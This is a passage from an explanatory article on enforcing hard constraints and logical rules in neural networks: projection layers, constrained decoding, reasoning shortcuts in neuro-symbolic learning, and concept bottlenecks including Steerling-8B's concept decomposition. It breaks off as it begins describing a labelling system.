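They tested the layer on planning problems in which the network had to find the set of numbers that minimized a given function while satisfying the rules. The largest problem had 1,000 numbers, 500 equations and 500 limits. The table compares the layer's median time per problem with a conventional solver's.

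| Numbers to choose | Shape of the cost function | Network with projection | Conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Simple bowl | 5.5 ms | 0.6 ms |
| 1,000 | Simple bowl | 6.3 ms | 60 ms |
| 100 | Wavy | 5.6 ms | 33 ms |
| 1,000 | Wavy | 6.3 ms | 10.2 s |

The solver was faster on small, simple problems, and it needed no training. On the largest wavy problem, the network was about 1,600 times as fast as the solver, but its answers were only approximately optimal. Grontas and colleagues counted an answer as good if it broke no rule by more than 0.001 and its value for the quantity being minimized was at most 5% above the solver's.

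Projection can also interfere with training. Suppose an output may not exceed 100 and the right answer is 90. Raw outputs of 110 and 150 both become 100, so a small change to either doesn't affect the loss. The gradient is therefore zero and provides no signal to lower them. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) addresses this by mapping outputs to points strictly inside the allowed set instead of on its edge.

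Curved constraints usually require repeated approximation. *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection* (2026) treats the constraint as a straight line near the current answer, moves to that line and repeats. A cap on the number of steps guarantees that a vehicle's computer finishes in time, but if the method reaches the cap before converging, the path may still break the constraint. *DiffSlack* (2026) also handles curved constraints. It first trains the network with penalties so that its outputs nearly satisfy the constraints before projection begins.

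All these layers correct the output for one input at a time. That is enough for the diabetes rule if a single network outputs all ten risks together. If it predicts a 5% risk within five years and a 4% risk within six, projection changes both to 4.5%. But the blood-pressure rule compares outputs for two different inputs, so correcting one patient's risk can't ensure the right order unless the correction takes the other patients into account.

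Designers can build some of these comparisons into the architecture. If every weight between the blood pressure input and the output is positive or zero, and the neurons' activation functions never decrease, then raising the blood pressure cannot lower the predicted risk. For more general rules, even checking whether a trained network obeys them is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case (Francobaldi, 2026). *SMILE*, the framework from the same paper, makes checking easier by adding a cautious estimate of the outputs one part of the network can produce, and it uses an optimisation solver during training to enforce the rule. It guarantees properties including monotonicity, the kind of rule in the blood pressure example, with accuracy comparable to that of methods designed for a single property.

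### Constrained decoding in language models

A language model's output is a sequence of tokens, and the most common hard constraints on it concern form. A program that reads a database query or a table in a fixed format will fail if a bracket is missing. In constrained decoding, a parser tracks the text so far and identifies which tokens could still lead to a valid result. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero (called masking) and scales up the rest so they add up to one. Any text the model completes is then valid.

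However, masking changes which valid text the model is likely to produce. Suppose a model can begin a query with A or B, and the grammar allows both. The model usually finishes A with a feature that the grammar lacks, so only 1% of the endings it writes for A are valid.

| Opening | Probability of the opening | Probability of a valid ending | Both together | Share of valid outputs | Share under masking |
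|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

With masking, 90% of the queries start with A, compared with 9% if we let the model write freely and keep only the valid queries. Both openings are legal, so the mask doesn't affect the first choice. Once the model has chosen A, the mask forces it to write an ending it would almost never write on its own.

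*AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general formula for this distortion. For each valid output, the formula takes the total probability that the model gave to allowed tokens at each step and multiplies these totals together. Masking multiplies the odds of one output against another by the second output's product divided by the first's. If the ending is treated as a single step, this ratio is 0.9/0.01, or 90, in the example here, which turns odds of 1 to 10 for A into 9 to 1.

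The exact correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without constraints, would produce a valid text. For the two openings, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which rescale to the correct 9% and 91%. Calculating that chance exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is impractical for real grammars.

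Discarding invalid texts and trying again produces the right proportions, but takes about ten attempts per valid query in this example. Other methods learn from earlier attempts which openings tend to fail. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of a valid ending in advance. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 texts freely and record which are valid. They then train a small model on these results to predict validity from the parser's current position and the next token.

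On grammars for logical formulas and database queries, this approach brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long. ASAp, a method that learns while it generates, took up to 20 times as long as masking and on average ended up further from the correct distribution.

*GrammarRL* (2026) changes the language model itself by applying the mask during reinforcement learning, in which the model produces complete answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The model can then learn to begin answers in ways that lead to good, valid endings.

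A distorted distribution matters most if it makes the answers worse. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using six language models that wrote short TypeScript programs. The constraint was meant to prevent syntax and type errors, such as using text where the program needs a number. Yet in almost every setting, the models wrote more programs that passed all their tests when they were unconstrained. At the lowest level of randomness, 82.3% of the programs by Qwen-2.5-32B, the most successful model, passed without the constraint and 72.3% passed with it.

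The main cause was that the constraint also rejected some valid programs. For instance, the software did not support calling a helper function before defining it. When a model tried to do this, the mask pushed it towards unlikely text, which sometimes continued until the time or token limit. Fine-tuning the models on programs that fit the constraint reduced such timeouts by 53% to 73% and closed much of the gap.

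Biagiola and colleagues then varied how complete a syntax constraint was. A complete constraint increased the number of correct programs by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. With incomplete constraints, models wrote up to 97% fewer correct programs than with the complete one. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and since the largest gained least, current models may gain even less from a complete constraint, though an incomplete one could still harm their results.

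### How the value of a rule changes with the amount of data

If examples can eventually teach a rule, enforcing it should help most when examples are scarce. *Injecting Domain Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Silvestri, Lombardi and Milano, 2020) tested this on a puzzle in which the player fills a 10-by-10 grid with the numbers 1 to 10 so that no number appears twice in any row or column. A network took a partly filled grid and proposed one more entry, and a solver checked whether the grid could still be completed.

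Silvestri and colleagues removed entries one at a time from 10,000 completed grids to make about 730,000 examples. One network learned from these alone. Others were also penalized, some for entries that broke the row rule and the rest for entries that broke either of the two rules. Even with all the data, the rules noticeably improved the networks' proposals, and the row rule alone gave about half of the improvement. With only 50,000 examples, the network without rules became much worse, while the one with both rules became only slightly worse.

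Their explanation supports the argument about the cost of teaching knowledge through training data. An example shows one acceptable entry, whereas the rules apply to all 1,000 combinations of cell and number at once. The researchers made around 700,000 examples from just 100 completed grids by removing the entries in many different orders, but the network without rules still did far worse than the one with both.

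The timing of the rules also mattered. Filtering out illegal entries after training greatly improved random guesses but barely helped the trained networks. The networks seem to have learned from the data whether a legal entry leaves the rest of the grid solvable, which the filter cannot check.

A more recent benchmark gives a less favourable picture of some constraint methods. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, generated artificial tasks in which a network gives a set of yes-or-no answers that must satisfy a logical formula. They compared a network without constraints with three alternatives:

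- **The CCN+ layer** corrects the answers with an approximate procedure, during training as well as afterwards.
- **Exact repair** leaves training unchanged and uses a solver to flip as few answers as possible until the formula holds.
- **The sequence model** never receives the formula. It gives its answers one after another and takes the earlier ones into account.

The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the unconstrained network. A set of answers counts as correct only if every answer in it is right.

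| Training examples | CCN+ layer | Exact repair | Sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.8% | +5.3% | +8.4% |
| 400 | 0.0% | +6.1% | +9.4% |
| 4,000 | −0.6% | +2.9% | +6.1% |
| 8,000 | −0.9% | +2.4% | +4.8% |
| 16,000 | −1.3% | +1.7% | +3.9% |

Exact repair helped at every training set size, though much less with 16,000 examples than with 400. The CCN+ layer's results could mostly be due to chance, but its drop in performance at 16,000 examples is about twice the standard error. On tasks with numerical answers, a different correction layer did clearly worse than no constraint. Its preparatory calculations also timed out on the more complex formulas, while exact repair handled all of them. Buleshnyi and colleagues suspect that the layers do badly because they adjust answers one by one instead of finding the nearest valid set.

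The sequence model was the most accurate at every training-set size, even with only 80 examples, which is harder to explain by the amount of data needed to teach the rule. In a related test, it broke the formula in 1.1% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the unconstrained network. The unconstrained network gives each answer separately, so it cannot coordinate them however many examples it has. The sequence model removes that limitation by letting later answers depend on earlier ones, without being given the rule.

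But the test suited learning from data, because the generator had made every training example obey the formula. The labels in the road videos did not all obey their rules. The sequence model also cannot guarantee that its output obeys the formula, and Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding exact repair to it. A rule may improve accuracy less as training data accumulate, but an engineer who cannot accept a single violation still needs to enforce the rule on the network's output.

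### What a guarantee covers

A hard constraint guarantees only that the output follows the written rule, so the output can still be wrong. A network prevented from labelling a light both red and green can still label a red light green. In the diabetes study, random forests, which combine many decision trees, broke the rule about rising risk least often but predicted five-year risk least accurately. The type constraint made CodeLlama-34B's programs compile more often (95.2% against 93.3% at a medium level of randomness), but fewer of them passed their tests (45.0% against 49.9%).

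A guarantee about a network's outputs also does not show how the network reached them. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe an error from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers trained networks to detect the disease in chest scans. The scans without Covid came from a collection of children's scans, so the networks learned to tell adults from children. They would still have been judging age even if a projection layer had made the probabilities of "Covid" and "no Covid" add up to one for every patient.

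## Applying logical rules to concepts the network learns

Neuro-symbolic prediction applies rules to the concepts a network identifies in its input, which rules on the output alone leave unconstrained. A neural network turns raw input, such as a photograph, into concepts that people can name, and a logical program derives the answer from them. People label only the answers. The hope is that training the network to produce right answers under the rules will also teach it the right concepts, because those concepts lead to right answers.

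### Learning digits from their sums

In the standard example, the task is to add two handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two images and their sum, and nobody labels the digits themselves. The network gives each image ten probabilities, one for each digit, and the program does the addition. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, give a general formula for such systems. When the concepts determine a single answer, it reduces to

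P(answer | input) = Σ P(concepts | input), summed over every combination of concepts that leads to that answer

Suppose the labelled sum is 1, so the digits must be 0 and 1, in either order. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 0 and 0.2 of being a 1. For the second image, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5. The probability of the right sum is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.43. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability, and the quickest way is to make it more confident that the second image is a 1. A label for the sum therefore teaches the network something about each digit.

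The best-known system of this kind is DeepProbLog. After training, its program still derives every answer from the concepts by the rules, which makes the rules a hard constraint. The number of combinations in the sum can grow exponentially with the number of concepts, so DeepProbLog first compiles the rules into a more compact form.

### The semantic loss

A designer can also turn the rule into a penalty. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rule:

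semantic loss = −log Σ (Π pᵢ over the variables that are true in x) × (Π (1 − pᵢ) over the variables that are false in x), summed over every assignment x that satisfies the rule

Here pᵢ is the network's probability that variable i is true. Suppose the rule is "exactly one of A and B is true", and the network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.3. Two assignments satisfy the rule:

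- A true and B false, with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- A false and B true, with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The total is 0.62, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. The loss falls to 0.20 if the network moves to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, or to 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The penalty is lower when the network makes a definite choice, but it is the same whichever variable the network chooses.

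Xu and colleagues used this penalty to train a network to classify handwritten digits with few labels. Their rule was that each image shows exactly one of the ten digits, and it can be applied to unlabelled images too. With 100 labelled images and about 50,000 unlabelled ones, accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 78.5% for the same network trained on the labelled images alone. With 1,000 labels, the figures were 98.8% and 94.3%, and with all the labels there was no real difference. Much of the gain came from discouraging uncertain predictions, since the network reached 96.3% with 100 labels when trained with a general penalty on uncertainty and no logical rule.

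### Right answers from wrong concepts

In that experiment, the network learned which digit was which from a few labels, but rules alone may not be enough to teach this. For example, a network might be trained to say whether exactly one of two handwritten symbols, each a 0 or a 1, is a 1, with labels only for the answers. If it reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, it still gets every answer right.

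| True symbols | Right answer | Symbols as the network reads them | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | No | 1 and 1 | No |
| 0 and 1 | Yes | 1 and 0 | Yes |
| 1 and 0 | Yes | 0 and 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 1 | No | 0 and 0 | No |

This is a reasoning shortcut, a solution that satisfies the rules while assigning the wrong meanings to the concepts in them. More examples cannot remove it, because the table already covers every possible case, but changing the question can. If the labels gave the sum of the two symbols, the swapped network would answer 2 for a pair of 0s, and training would correct it. Adding digits from 0 to 9 also has no shortcut, as long as the same network reads each image separately and the training data include every pair. For example, two images of a 7 sum to 14, and 7 is the only digit that gives 14 when added to itself.

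The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives a more serious example. A car must stop if its camera shows a red light or a pedestrian. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights always stops when it should, although its explanation for stopping is sometimes false. This shortcut does no harm as long as people need only correct answers on the original task. But if someone installs the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will also fail to stop for pedestrians.

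### Satisfying "if P then Q" by never asserting P

A network can also satisfy a rule of the form "if P then Q" by not predicting P, since the rule is true whenever P is false. Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested this in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* with a digit classifier that had labels for every digit except 6. They gave it unlabelled 6s, upside-down copies of them, and the rule that if the upside-down copy is a 9, the original is a 6. The network could satisfy the rule by learning to recognize 6s or by no longer classifying upside-down images as 9s.

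The evasion is often the easier change. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 that the upside-down copy is a 9, but only 0.1 that the original is a 6, because it has never seen a labelled 6. The rule fails only if the copy is a 9 and the original is not a 6, so it holds with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. Raising the probability of a 6 by 0.1 increases this to 0.52, while lowering the probability of a 9 by 0.1 increases it to 0.55. In the experiment, a network trained with the semantic loss never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9 and never recognised a 6.

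### When shortcuts arise, and the limits of four remedies

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) traces shortcuts to four conditions that occur together: the rules give the same answers for different concepts, the training data lack the combinations of concepts that would separate them, the loss does not penalise the confusion, and the network can represent it. Changing any one of these conditions can remove shortcuts.

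Marconato, Teso and Passerini show in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) how to count the solutions when one network reads all the concepts together and the data cover every combination. If n combinations lead to the same answer, the network can read each of them as any of the n and still get the answer right, which allows nⁿ mappings. The total number of solutions is the product of these counts over all answers. If the question is whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s, four combinations lead to "yes" and four to "no", so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions, of which one is intended.

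**Restricting the network.** The easiest remedy is to make the same network read each symbol separately. For three bits, this leaves only the intended solution, because swapping 0 and 1 would turn three 0s into three 1s and change the answer. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system until they had 30 highly accurate networks of each. Without the restriction, every network learned a shortcut on the three-bit task, as did between 83% and 100% of those that added digits. No network learned a shortcut on either task with the restriction. But it works only if each concept has its own part of the input, which is not the case when pedestrians and traffic lights appear in the same photograph.

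The restriction is also not enough when the training data leave out too many combinations. In one test, the data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each either all even or all odd. The even pairs were 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 4 and 6, and 4 and 8, in either order. If the network reads a 4 as the digit t, it must read 6 as 10 − t, 0 as t − 4, 8 as 12 − t and 2 as t − 2 to get the sums right. Every t from 4 to 9 gives valid digits, so there are six solutions for the even digits. There are also six for the odd digits, which makes 36 combined solutions, 35 of them shortcuts. In one shortcut, the network reads every digit as the one five places away, so it reads 0 + 6 as 5 + 1.

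Marconato and colleagues tried several additions to the training on this task. The table shows how well the networks identified the digits, scored out of 100. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
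| Even use of digits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels and even use | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

**Reconstruction** adds a second network that redraws the input from the concepts. This penalises a network that reads two different digits as the same one, but not one that swaps them. On the three-bit task, perfect reconstruction reduces the 65,536 solutions to 4! × 4! = 576.

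**Concept labels.** On the even-and-odd task, labels for 4 and 9 are enough in principle, because once the network reads one even digit and one odd digit correctly, the sums determine the rest. In practice, these labels helped little until the researchers also penalized the network for using some digits more than others. When a network reads all the concepts together, a label for one combination determines only how it reads that combination. The three-bit task then needs labels for all eight combinations, or for six if reconstruction is perfect, and each extra bit doubles the number of combinations.

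**Extra tasks.** Marconato and colleagues also trained networks on only three sums: 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3. A network can get all three right by reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, and the trained networks scored about zero on identifying the digits. That misreading gives wrong products, since 1 × 3 becomes 0 × 4. When the networks had to give both the sum and the product, all three systems scored above 98. This remedy requires a second set of labelled answers and someone who can find a task that rules out such misreadings.

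The results were less encouraging on photographs of real traffic, where 21 concepts determine four driving actions. Trained only on action labels, DeepProbLog scored 71 for actions and 39 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 61 but lowered the action score to 68. Some of the concept labels were poor. In many scenes where a left turn was possible, annotators had marked as absent the concepts that would justify it.

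### Checking whether the rules fix the meanings

It would help to know before training whether a set of rules allows shortcuts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a logic problem. Each network output must be assigned a meaning, and the rules and labelled answers limit which combinations of meanings are possible. They give these limits to a logic solver, rule out the intended assignment, and have the solver search for another. Any assignment it finds is a shortcut, and if it finds none, the rules and labelled answers allow only the intended meanings.

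In the simplest example, four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the only known facts are that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Even if no two images may have the same digit, eight assignments fit: the intended one and seven shortcuts. Labelling the first image as 0 forces the last to be 3 and leaves two assignments. Labelling the second image as 1 then leaves only the intended one. In general, if there are k shortcuts and r concepts, identifying the intended assignment takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. Here log₄ 8 = 1.5, so the minimum is two labels. One label for every output whose meaning is in doubt is always enough.

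Testing only whether two concepts can be swapped misses some shortcuts. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the symbol before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two of them breaks a rule, but no rule is broken if all three shift by one, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0.

Takemura and colleagues prove three results about how hard these problems are:

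- Deciding whether the rules exclude every shortcut is coNP-complete. One alternative assignment is enough to prove that a shortcut exists, but no known method can rule out all of them quickly in every case.
- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.
- Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. A repair is a set of extra statements, chosen from a given list, that removes every shortcut. Each statement fixes the meaning of one or more outputs.

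These results concern the worst case. The solver took less than 0.6 seconds on each of eight benchmark tasks, although it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues then repaired the rules by fixing one meaning at a time until the solver found no alternative.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if no two outputs share a meaning | Meanings fixed in the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
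| Exactly one of two symbols is a 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of even or odd pairs | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Digit equations (MNIST-Math) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Visual logic (CLE4EVR) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | about 7 |
| Visual logic (Kandinsky) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
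| Driving (SDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |

The repairs started from the rules without assuming that every output has a different meaning. The digit tasks needed only one or two statements. BDD-OIA, the traffic photographs from the earlier experiment, needed 21 statements covering all 21 outputs, so the rules did not settle the meaning of any of them. The rules also did not settle the meaning of any of the eight Kandinsky outputs. This is partly because, outside the digit tasks, the researchers gave the solver only two to eight artificial cases. A full training set might exclude many of the shortcuts.

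The CLE4EVR figure comes from choosing the outputs at random, which succeeded in 80% of runs, while the researchers' main method failed. Takemura and colleagues link the failure on SDD-OIA to how hard it is to find the smallest repair. This difficulty does not fully explain the failure, because fixing all 21 meanings should leave no alternative, even if the repair is inefficient.

### A remedy from logic programming

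Fixing the meanings on paper does not guarantee that training will find them. Takemura and Inoue propose a training method, MatLP, that is meant to make rules more effective. It writes the rules as a matrix in which each row is a rule and each column is a statement or its negation. The network's outputs supply the truth values, between 0 and 1, and the program calculates how far the conditions of each rule hold:

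truth of n conditions together = max(0, sum of their truth values − (n − 1))

Two conditions with values of 0.9 and 0.8 have a combined value of 0.7. Breaking a rule makes a "violation" statement true, and training pushes its value towards zero. Takemura and Inoue argue that this works better than looser combinations of logic and probability because each statement corresponds to one network output, so training can directly correct the output responsible.

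On the task with no labels for 6, MatLP recognised 92% of the 6s and DeepStochLog, an existing system, recognised 98%, while DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and NeurASP (another logic-based system) recognised none. MatLP also failed to classify 78% of the upside-down 6s as 9s, compared with 35% for DeepStochLog, so it still evaded the rule to some extent. When 9 was the missing digit, MatLP recognised 66% of the 9s and DeepStochLog 96%.

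Takemura and Inoue also tested how much extra rules help. They began with four sums (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4), which allow the network to misread 2, 3 and 4. The table shows the percentage of digits the network identified correctly as they added more sums.

| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatLP | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed one by one | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
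| NeurASP, rule of addition | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The starting score of 41% almost equals the share of 0s and 1s among the test images, which suggests that the networks classified those two digits correctly and the other three wrongly. Adding the fifth sum is logically enough to determine all five digits, because the first two sums fix 0 and 1, the fifth fixes 2, and the remaining sums then fix 3 and 4. Yet MatLP needed all seven sums to identify nearly every digit. How the rules were written also mattered, since NeurASP learned the digits from five sums only when its program listed the possible pairs.

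DeepProbLog's score stayed far below the 20% expected from random guessing, even when the rules allowed only one reading, so the cause may be a problem with training or the set-up rather than a shortcut. MatLP scored slightly lower than several other systems in a test of addition with remainders, and Takemura and Inoue tested it only on handwritten digits.

### What the rules save and what they bring back

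Rules can greatly reduce the number of labels people need to provide, as the experiment with 100 labelled digits showed. But a rule such as "stop for a red light or a pedestrian" only relates concepts to each other and to the answer. It does not describe what a pedestrian looks like. If the network cannot learn this from the answers, people have to supply it through concept labels, more rules or more tasks.

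The digit benchmarks needed one or two fixed meanings, or three extra sums for MatLP, while the traffic photographs needed a meaning for each of the 21 concepts. A fixed meaning takes one line in the solver, but a network has to learn it from labelled images. Labelling all 21 concepts in the 16,000 training photographs takes about 336,000 yes-or-no judgements, compared with 64,000 for the four driving actions. Rules meant to reduce labelling can therefore increase it if people need the concepts to be right as well as the actions.

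Labeling the concepts may be possible with less work. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes networks that use prototypes, which are reference points for each concept. It reports that these networks learn much better concepts from very few labels, including on the traffic photographs. The method reduces the number of shortcuts if inputs that share a concept form clusters in the network's internal representation. A large pretrained model could also label the concepts, but Marconato and colleagues warn in their overview that such models can get even basic concepts wrong.

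People also have to detect the problem, which they can't do from the accuracy of the answers. The most direct check is to compare the network's concepts with labels, which people again have to provide. When there are no such labels, the overview suggests training several networks to high accuracy and comparing their concepts. If the concepts differ, the rules and data don't fully determine what they mean, but even if they match, the networks may still have learned the same shortcut.

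## Making predictions pass through named human concepts

When answers and rules do not determine what a network's concepts mean, people can label the concepts too. A concept bottleneck model learns from those labels and bases its answer on the named concepts alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classification in 2020. Unlike the neuro-symbolic systems, it needs no written rules, because it learns from examples how to predict the answer from the concepts.

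### Telling gulls apart

An adult herring gull has a pale grey back and pink legs, while an adult lesser black-backed gull has a dark grey back and yellow legs. A concept bottleneck model could tell them apart in two stages. A concept network first uses the photograph to estimate the probabilities of two concepts, "dark back" and "yellow legs". A species formula then predicts the species from those two probabilities alone.

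Each stage has its own loss. The concept loss compares the two probabilities with labels for the bird's back and legs, and the species loss compares the answer with the true species. In joint training, both stages learn together by minimising

total loss = species loss + λ × concept loss

The stages can also train separately. The species formula then learns from the true concept labels instead of the concept network's estimates.

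Suppose the species formula has become

score = 4 × (dark back) + 4 × (yellow legs) − 4

where a positive score means a lesser black-backed gull. For a herring gull photographed in shadow, the concept network gives 0.9 for "dark back" and 0.3 for "yellow legs". The score is 0.8, so the model names the wrong species. A birdwatcher who reads the two values can see that the legs in the photograph are pink, and sets "yellow legs" to 0. The score drops to −0.4 and the answer changes to herring gull. An ordinary network would give the birdwatcher nothing to correct except the answer.

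### Leakage

This correction works only if the value for "yellow legs" depends only on the legs, and joint training can make concept values depend on other features. Glaucous gulls and herring gulls both have pale backs and pink legs, so the two concepts cannot distinguish them. They differ in their wingtips, which are white on the glaucous gull and black on the herring gull. The concept network can learn to give "dark back" a value of 0.02 when the wingtips are white and 0.10 when they are black. Both values are close to the correct label of 0, so the concept loss hardly rises, but the species formula can now use the difference to distinguish the two species.

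This is leakage, information that a network encodes in a concept's value beyond what the concept means. It makes corrections unreliable. If the birdwatcher sets "dark back" to exactly 0 for a herring gull, which is the right label, the species formula will misclassify the bird as a glaucous gull.

One way to measure leakage is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 and see how much accuracy falls. If the model separates the two pale gulls 95% of the time with the original values and 50% with rounded ones, the 45-point drop is the accuracy that came from the decimals. A more general measure of leakage is how much more the predicted concept values reveal about the species than the true concept labels do.

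A harsher test uses concepts unrelated to the task. Some models can score how well a photograph matches any word, so a designer could build a bottleneck from 200 random words. Such a bottleneck can still identify birds far more accurately than chance, because each score is a different measurement of the photograph and the final stage can learn which combinations go with which bird. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its concepts as their names suggest.

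Leakage can be worth tolerating when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it was for the glaucous gull, because a model without leakage then cannot give the right answer however long it trains. Concept embedding models, a variant from 2022, loosen the bottleneck to recover accuracy. That is reasonable for someone who mainly wants the species, but less so for someone who wants to read or correct the concepts. Another option is to give the extra information its own channel, so that it is less likely to be encoded under the wrong concept's name.

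### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Guide Labs, an interpretability company, used separate channels in Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and works through a text in blocks of 64 tokens, while most language models write one token at a time.

At each position, a transformer produces a hidden state, h, a list of 4,096 numbers. Normally the output layer converts this list directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a module that first divides the list into three:

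h = k + u + ε

- **Known concepts, k.** Steerling has 33,732 of these, each with a name and training labels. Each has an activation between 0 and 1 and a direction, which is a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results.
- **Discovered concepts, u.** The module combines another 101,196 concepts in the same way, but they have no labels and the network settles their meaning during training.
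- **The residual, ε.** This is whatever remains of h after subtracting the other two.

The output layer is linear. To score a token, it multiplies each number in h by a weight for that token and adds the products. A linear calculation on a sum gives the same result as adding the calculations on its parts, so the score splits exactly:

score of token y = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + ε·W(y)

Here W(y) is the token's list of weights, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". Each concept contributes its activation times the dot product of its direction with W(y).

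Suppose the model is about to write "risk", and the concept "Risk and Danger" has an activation of 0.8 and a dot product of 2.5, so it contributes 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to the word's score. If the other known concepts contribute 0.5, the discovered ones 1.2 and the residual 0.3, the total is 4.0. Deleting "Risk and Danger" while holding everything else fixed lowers the score to exactly 2.0. The final version of Steerling uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts at each position, so a person has at most 160 concept contributions to inspect there. In one of Guide Labs' examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The leading concepts behind part of the answer included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address".

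The split is exact because ε is defined as whatever remains, so the three parts would add up to h even if every concept had a meaningless name. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version with no residual in the final sum, so every prediction had to pass through the two groups of concepts. Guide Labs later tested both designs at about a billion parameters. Accuracy at choosing sensible endings for short passages was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it, and the company kept the residual.

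### The losses that give the parts their meaning

Steerling trains with four losses. The language modelling loss measures the model's error in predicting masked tokens. The other three are meant to keep the concepts distinct and consistent with their labels.

The concept loss has to work with imprecise labels. Each label covers a chunk of text, usually a few sentences, and does not identify the tokens that express the concept. The training program therefore calculates the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

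P(concept in chunk) = 1 − Π (1 − activation at token t), multiplied over every token t in the chunk

For a chunk of three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.712. If the chunk has the label, the loss is −ln 0.712, or about 0.34. One activation near 1 anywhere in the chunk is enough to bring this loss close to zero.

The reconstruction loss shrinks the residual by training the discovered concepts to account for the part of h that the correctly labelled known concepts do not. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and discovered parts, which discourages the discovered concepts from duplicating the known ones. It measures only linear relationships, so the two parts can still share information in nonlinear ways.

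Two further measures made predictions depend more on the concepts. Guide Labs randomly deleted the residual during training, raising the deletion rate from 10% to 30% in the last stage. It also sometimes replaced the network's activations for known concepts with the true labels, a technique called teacher forcing. A true label carries no information beyond the concept itself, so the output layer cannot learn to rely on extra information hidden in the activations. The replacement rate began at 100%, fell to 50% during the main training run, and reached zero by the end of the last stage.

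Guide Labs tested this on the billion-parameter models by having a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name matched the tokens that its direction promoted most. When teacher forcing stopped early in training, the average rating stalled at about 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when teacher forcing continued at 50%. The models did equally well on tests of language ability, so those tests could not have revealed that the names matched the concepts' effects less closely when teacher forcing stopped early.

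### Labelling more than a trillion tokens

No existing list of concepts covered the range of text that a language model trains on, so Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas. It works in three steps:

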